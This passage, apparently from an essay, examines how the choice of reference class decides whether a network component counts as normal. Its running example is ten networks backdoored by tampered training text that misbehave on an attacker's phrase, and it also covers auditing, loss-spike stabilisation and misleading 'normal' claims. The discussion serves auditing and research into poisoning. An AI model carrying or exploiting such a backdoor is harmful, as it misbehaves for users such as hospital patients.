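4. Repeat until the models rarely disagree. The process has to end, because the squared error can't fall below zero.

Suppose two models predict whether each of the 100 networks has the planted component. The first uses the training text and assigns a probability of 1 to the ten affected networks and 0 to the rest. The second doesn't use the text and assigns 0.1 to every network. Both sets of predictions average 0.1, which matches the frequency across all 100 networks. But the observed frequency among the ten affected networks is 1, not 0.1, so the second model has to be revised.

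This improves on Reichenbach and Salmon for anyone who has to make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two fairly accurate models would need about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases to agree to within 0.05 on 95 percent of cases. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough scale.

The result doesn't settle any particular case. The two models may still disagree about the remaining 5 percent, and the network we care about may be in that 5 percent. Each correction depends on a frequency in a sizeable group, whereas a single network either has the component or doesn't. Roth and Tolbert say that their method cannot eliminate the problem for individuals.

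It is also hard to collect enough cases. A researcher could easily measure 34,000 neurons in one network, but they would all come from one training run. Those measurements can show which neurons in that network tend to matter, but not what a different training text would have produced. To learn that, researchers would have to use whole networks as the cases, and they are unlikely to train 34,000 large ones.

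A more basic difficulty in using the method to judge normality is that it requires an outcome we can observe, such as whether a network has a certain component or gives a wrong answer. We can't observe whether a component is abnormal without first choosing a class. In our example, both models end up correctly predicting that the affected networks have the planted component, but we can't conclude from this whether having it is normal.

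We could choose a different outcome, such as whether a network will misbehave in use. The method would then help us predict which networks to worry about, much as doctors use bone density to predict fractures. But someone would first have to decide that misbehaviour was the outcome that mattered.

### Choosing a class for a purpose

Once we know why we want to compare networks, some classes are clearly better than others. The table lists several purposes, a suitable class for each, and what an engineer would learn about the planted component.

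| Purpose | Suitable class | Result for the planted component |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Other seeds of the same recipe | Typical, so the cause lies in the recipe |
| Finding what fine-tuning changed | The parent model | Unchanged, if the parent already had it |
| Finding faults that a fine-tuned model inherited | Networks trained on independently collected text | Unusual |
| Studying what networks learn in general | Networks with many recipes and architectures | Unusual, so probably peculiar to some training text |

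The first result is useful even though the component counts as normal. It indicates that nothing unusual happened in this run, so rerunning the recipe with a new seed won't help and the engineer should inspect the data instead.

An audit needs more than one reference class because the auditor is asking more than one question. Networks trained on independent text are also hard to find, since developers collect much of their text from the public web, and models from different companies may have been trained on the same tampered pages. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know what the networks were trained on, and most developers don't publish that.

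A broad class is useful for studying networks in general, even though it mixes designs. A researcher who wants to know whether networks usually develop induction heads should include many training recipes. Comparing networks from a single recipe would show more clearly whether a particular induction head is too weak.

We can test whether a reference class serves a given purpose. In our example, comparing each network with all 100 identifies the ten that misbehave, while comparing the tampered networks only with each other identifies none. It is therefore a fact that the wider class is better for finding dangerous networks. An attacker checking that the tampering had worked every time would have good reason to use the narrower class.

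Real cases are less clear. When the loss spikes began in the 32-billion-weight run, Marin's engineers saw many more of them than in their earlier 8-billion-weight run or their 70-billion-weight trials. But Marin also records that the new model performed far better than their other test models for the computation used. This reassured the engineers, though they noted that the training data were different and the batches much larger. Outside advisers were divided, and some told them the run was doomed.

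Both comparisons were accurate. The network was learning unusually well, and its loss was unusually unstable. The second comparison better predicted whether the original design could finish training, but this was not obvious at the time. Knowing the purpose narrowed the choice, but the engineers still needed evidence about which signs predict failure.

The engineers also used a much smaller class, the 128 most recent training steps. If an update to the weights was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, the software reduced it. Such a class is always available, but it can become useless if the recent steps were themselves unstable. So when the engineers tried to rescue the run, they filled the history with values from the last good checkpoint. This helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned.

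If we choose a reference class by purpose, we accept part of Kingma's conclusion. Facts about training don't determine what anyone should want from a comparison, and people with different aims can reasonably choose different classes. But these aims mostly reflect ordinary values, such as wanting a model that doesn't misbehave. Once we have stated the aim, facts about training can show that one class serves it better than another.

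### Relative and arbitrary verdicts

A verdict about whether a component is normal can depend on the reference class and still be a matter of fact. A mountain's height similarly depends on where we measure from. It may rise 1,200 metres above the valley beside it and 3,000 metres above the sea, and a surveyor can get either figure wrong. The planted component is typical of networks trained on the tampered text and rare among all 100, and anyone with the networks can check both claims.

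A verdict of normal or abnormal is arbitrary when the question being asked gives no reason for the choice of class. Someone might call a component abnormal without naming a class, or try several classes and report only the one that gives the desired result. A developer who wanted to reassure customers could truthfully say that a faulty network was normal for its training recipe. This would mislead the customers, who want to know whether the network is safe to use, not whether it resembles others with the same fault.

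Naming the class exposes this kind of trick but doesn't prevent it, since customers may not realize that the class is the wrong one for their question. It helps to state the purpose too, and to choose the class before looking at the scores. Even then, two classes may serve the purpose about equally well and give different results. Reporting both is then better than picking one and calling its result the component's true condition.

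Kingma's XST argument matters because doctors, patients and insurers have to decide whether a condition is a disease, and much can depend on the answer. Much less depends on whether an engineer calls an attention head "abnormal", so the engineer can usually leave the word out and state how the head compares with a named reference class.

Sometimes the engineer still needs a single answer, for example when a hospital has to decide whether to use one of the ten affected networks. The hospital needs to know whether the network will misbehave when a patient's message contains the attacker's phrase. It will, even if every other network trained on that text would do the same, so the hospital doesn't need to settle which class reveals the component's real nature.
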